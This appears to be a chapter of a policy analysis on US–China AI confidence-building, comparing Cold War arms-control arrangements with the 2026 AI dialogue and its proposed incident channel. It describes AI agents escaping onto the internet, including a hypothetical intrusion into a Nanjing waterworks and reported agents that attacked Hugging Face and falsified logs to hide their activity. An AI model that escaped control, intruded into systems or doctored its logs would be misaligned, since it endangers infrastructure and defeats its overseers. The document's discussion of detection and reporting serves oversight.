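The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely in the 1960s, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at its ships. The navies warned each other of dangerous exercises and met every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American naval officials reported that serious incidents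 became much rarer, although the fleets continued to follow each other. The agreement could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to sail, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

Later that year, the two countries measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In August 1988 Soviet scientists took their instruments to the Nevada test site, and in September American scientists took theirs to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. They compared the result with readings from distant seismic stations, which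 the Soviet side preferred. A new protocol included both methods, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. The experiment removed a technical objection to the treaty, though it did not make the two governments want it. It also gave weapons scientists on both sides personal contacts that they used in the 1990s to help secure Russian nuclear material.

President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies in 1955 so that the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's territory from the air, but Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. Governments did not sign a treaty until 1992, and they flew more than 1,500 missions after it came into force in 2002. The United States had better pictures from satellites, so the flights mattered most to smaller countries without them. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and the United States cited such restrictions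 when it left in 2020. Russia left the following year and invaded Ukraine two months later. The treaty had helped governments see what their neighbours were doing, but it did not deter the invasion.

The hotline and the naval agreement have the best records. Both dealt with dangers that neither side wanted, and people used them often enough to know how they worked.

### Calls that nobody answered

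The United States and China have had similar arrangements for decades, with poorer results. They set up regular naval consultations in 1998, but when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island in April 2001, senior Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers, later saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

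China had already cancelled the naval consultations and other military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not agree to resume them until November 2023. Beijing treated contact as a favour it could withdraw from a country that had offended it, whereas the Soviet navy had used it to avoid collisions. Some Chinese strategists also argue that safer encounters would encourage the United States to send ships and aircraft closer. Officials in Beijing could similarly suspect that a warning line for AI would make American laboratories more willing to run dangerous tests.

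Military contact has improved. The two navies held the year's second working group meeting in Shanghai in November 2026, as Global Times (2026) reported, and a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month. Neither group has yet had to handle a crisis like those of 2001 or 2023.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. Track 1 talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, after Biden and Xi approved them in California the previous November. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who were there. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese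 officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not rule out AI in the early-warning systems that detect incoming missiles, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Xiao notes that more than two years passed without official AI talks.

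The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials told reporters that they wanted a channel to discuss AI but had not decided its form. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that Beijing confirmed after the visit that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, and that both worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

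The first meeting took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the meeting. Putting the trade negotiators in charge helps because they meet often and know each other. But an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that the change would shift the talks towards trade-related subjects such as export controls, which had derailed the Geneva meeting.

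Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 25 September the White House released a fact sheet announcing a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

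The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day they also joined Vladimir Putin in a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

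It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the dialogue as due in November and suggested that it should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have since announced that the meeting happened. Officials may have met quietly or postponed it, but an unreported meeting would do little for a dialogue intended to build public confidence.

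Trade relations worsened that week when Washington announced plans on 25 November for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods. The day before, China had extended its suspension of a ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. The trade teams also run the AI dialogue, so a collapse of the truce could easily interrupt those talks.

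### Two accounts of the same agreements

The White House said in September that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Chinese officials still call it artificial intelligence. This difference is trivial, but others are more important.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | A first AI dialogue within the trade talks; willingness to continue, with the UN at the centre of global governance |
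| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous "major military actions" | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

The September entry in the Chinese column combines statements from two ministries. The Commerce Ministry's is in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Foreign Ministry's is in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), which quotes ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on the central role of the UN. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reported. This disagreement would not prevent the two governments from running a bilateral warning line, but it would hinder any arrangement that involved an international inspectorate.

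The military understanding is much less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version of what Xi told Trump, which concerns AI in general. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also finds no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's report.

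Even Bessent's own words allow two readings. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major" actions. Many warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically because a sailor would be too slow. The first wording would forbid an AI version of such a gun, while the second would probably allow it. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or somebody would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

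The Chinese government has not denied Bessent's account, and Xi's words are compatible with it, so it is reasonable to believe that the presidents discussed the subject and broadly agreed. But American officials would have no Chinese text to cite if a Chinese commander used an autonomous system.

### An intruder in the waterworks

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. A hypothetical case shows what it would need. On a Friday night, AI agents that a Californian company is testing escape onto the internet. They use rented servers in Germany to enter the control network of a waterworks in Nanjing. They change nothing, but they could open and close its valves.

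The waterworks will probably notice the intrusion first, as Hugging Face did in July. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure about an hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. The Chinese government may therefore know about the intrusion by Saturday morning, but it will not know that the intruder is an AI agent or that it came from California.

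Washington may not know about an incident at a US AI company, because no general federal law requires the company to report it. California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But its definition of loss of control requires a death or an injury, so an intrusion that hurt nobody might not count. China has a similar gap, because its AI companies' reporting duties mainly concern illegal content. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents.

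The first message through the channel would probably be China asking, "Is this yours?" American officials would have to ask every leading laboratory over a weekend, and might have to reply that they did not know yet. A channel that carried only the sender's own warnings would be no use at this stage, because China could not use it to ask the question.

The governments have not defined the threshold at which Washington, once it has found the company, would owe Beijing a warning. Triolo thinks that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger, which would cover the waterworks from the first login. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, in which case Washington would not have to warn Beijing until the water stopped.

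A low threshold produces earlier warnings but many more of them, and each reveals something about a company's failures. The governments could avoid choosing between a low and a high threshold by reporting at two levels. Technical staff would exchange notices of any unauthorised access, much as the navies handled complaints under the 1972 agreement, and would pass only the most serious cases to their leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach both presidents quickly. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

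A useful warning would list the servers the agents used, their login times, the accounts they entered and the commands they gave. It would also include whether the company had stopped them and who could answer questions. The waterworks could compare most of this with its own records. The company would be more reluctant to describe the software flaw the agents exploited, since the same flaw might exist in thousands of American systems. The Chinese side would not want to reveal how it detected the agents. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

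### Whether Beijing would believe the warning

Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, but from Nanjing they would look the same. A small calculation shows when a warning should make a difference. Let a be the chance, before any message, that the intrusion is an accident. Let w be the chance that the other government warns of a real accident, and f the chance that it sends a false warning to cover an attack. After a warning, the chance of an accident is

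aw ÷ (aw + (1 − a)f)

If the two explanations are equally likely at first, with w = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a warning raises the probability that the accident explanation is correct from 50% to 75%. That is somewhat reassuring, but perhaps not enough for a general deciding whether to retaliate.

The sender is more credible if it includes details an attacker would not want to give away. A full list of the accounts and servers lets the waterworks shut the agents out, so an attacker who sent it would lose its access. If this lowers f to 0.05, the chance that the incident was an accident rises to about 95%. An attacker could still give up one way in and keep another secret, so f never reaches zero.

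An engineer can establish which commands an agent gave without understanding the model or explaining why the agent gave them, as long as the records are sound. Agents may tamper with those records, however. According to VOA, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company could guard against this by sending its logs, as they are written, to a separate computer that the agents cannot reach, and publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them each day so it can show that nobody rewrote them afterwards.

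Opacity matters more for judging whether the intrusion will happen again. Chinese officials would want to know whether the company had told its agents to attack infrastructure, and whether it had removed the cause. The company could show them the agents' instructions. But it could not prove that training had left no tendency to break into networks, because nobody can prove this about a frontier model. After a second intrusion, the same explanation would be harder to accept even if it was true.

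Once a channel exists, the absence of a warning is also evidence. With the same numbers as before (w at 0.9 and f at 0.3), the chance that an intrusion is an accident falls to 12.5% if no warning comes, because a government that had caused an accident would usually have said so. But if companies report so few incidents that w is only 0.4, the chance stays at about 46%, and Beijing learns almost nothing from the silence. The danger is greatest when governments are wrong about these numbers. If Beijing thinks Washington hears about nearly every accident when it actually hears about fewer than half, Beijing will mistake an ordinary failure to report for evidence of an attack. Domestic reporting duties are therefore necessary for the channel to be safe as well as useful.

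### Who has signed what on military AI

Several broader, non-binding texts exist alongside the bilateral understanding from Shenzhen. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, mostly American allies and partners, but China and Russia have not. Endorsers say they will be able to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that other states endorsed later that year left this out.

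A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in February 2023, where both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

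The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution gave governments little to object to, since it affirmed that international law applies and asked for their views. China still favours setting such rules through the UN. In November 2026 its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

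A norm that armies could follow would have to specify which decisions people must make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an opponent. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target takes part in the decision but has little control over it. Governments could start with the most important case by agreeing that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon or pass on an order to do so. This would go a little further than the 2024 statement, and neither side is likely to want the freedom it would give up.

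### A trap, a show or a habit

Suspicion of the talks is strong in both countries. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in a dialogue to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened. The Commerce Department did tighten them in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Bessent argued on his return that the United States needed to keep its lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

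The talks may also be mainly for show. The presidents met three times over seven months in 2026 and discussed AI. The public results are a promised channel without a threshold, a dialogue whose second meeting may not have happened, and a military understanding that only one side has described. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support.

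McGuire nevertheless told the same audience that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could build confidence. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Track 2 talks help prepare for such a conversation. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues at universities and think tanks where American and Chinese experts discuss the shared dangers of AI.

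The historical record only partly supports the advocates of contact. American and Chinese officers had met regularly for years before August 2022, but Beijing still broke off their talks. The Soviet and American navies kept meeting through worse quarrels, most likely because their captains needed the rules every week. Contact lasts when the people involved have a job to do together. By that standard, an exchange of notices about escaped agents is more likely to last than a general dialogue on risks and benefits, because such agents have already turned up in other people's computers. Australia says one of them breached a government health portal.

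The suspicion that talks are a trap is least justified for the incident channel. A warning about an intruder does not slow anyone's research or hand over a model, and the victim will often find the intruder anyway. The suspicion is more reasonable for talks about limits, where the country that is behind has more to lose. Negotiators can avoid the subject that ended the Geneva talks by keeping export controls out of the channel.

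### Whether premise 6 holds

How much confidence rivals need in each other depends on what they want to do. In the two-state model, a state that sees only a modest risk of disaster should hold back only if it is fairly sure that its rival will too. Nothing in the record since Geneva gives either government reason to be that sure. Each has seen the other tighten controls or break off contact within days of a friendly summit or a quarrel.

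Premise 6 therefore fails for a general slowdown, which the two countries can neither verify now nor take on trust. It holds for a smaller group of steps that are worthwhile even if the other side cheats, such as warnings about escaped agents, shared definitions of an incident, and a joint rehearsal of confidential testing on an open model. The rehearsal would be the nearest equivalent of the 1988 experiment. Promises about matters such as the date of a training run or the result of an agreed test fall in between, because inspectors could check them if governments admitted the inspectors. For those promises, the premise is a reasonable hope supported by some working prototypes.

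Confidence in the incident channel could start to grow soon. Both governments could name the office that answers it, require their companies to report break-ins within a day or two, and send a test message every week, as the operators of the Moscow hotline did every hour. If Beijing still replies after the trade truce expires in January, that will be a better reason for confidence than any of the statements from Shenzhen.
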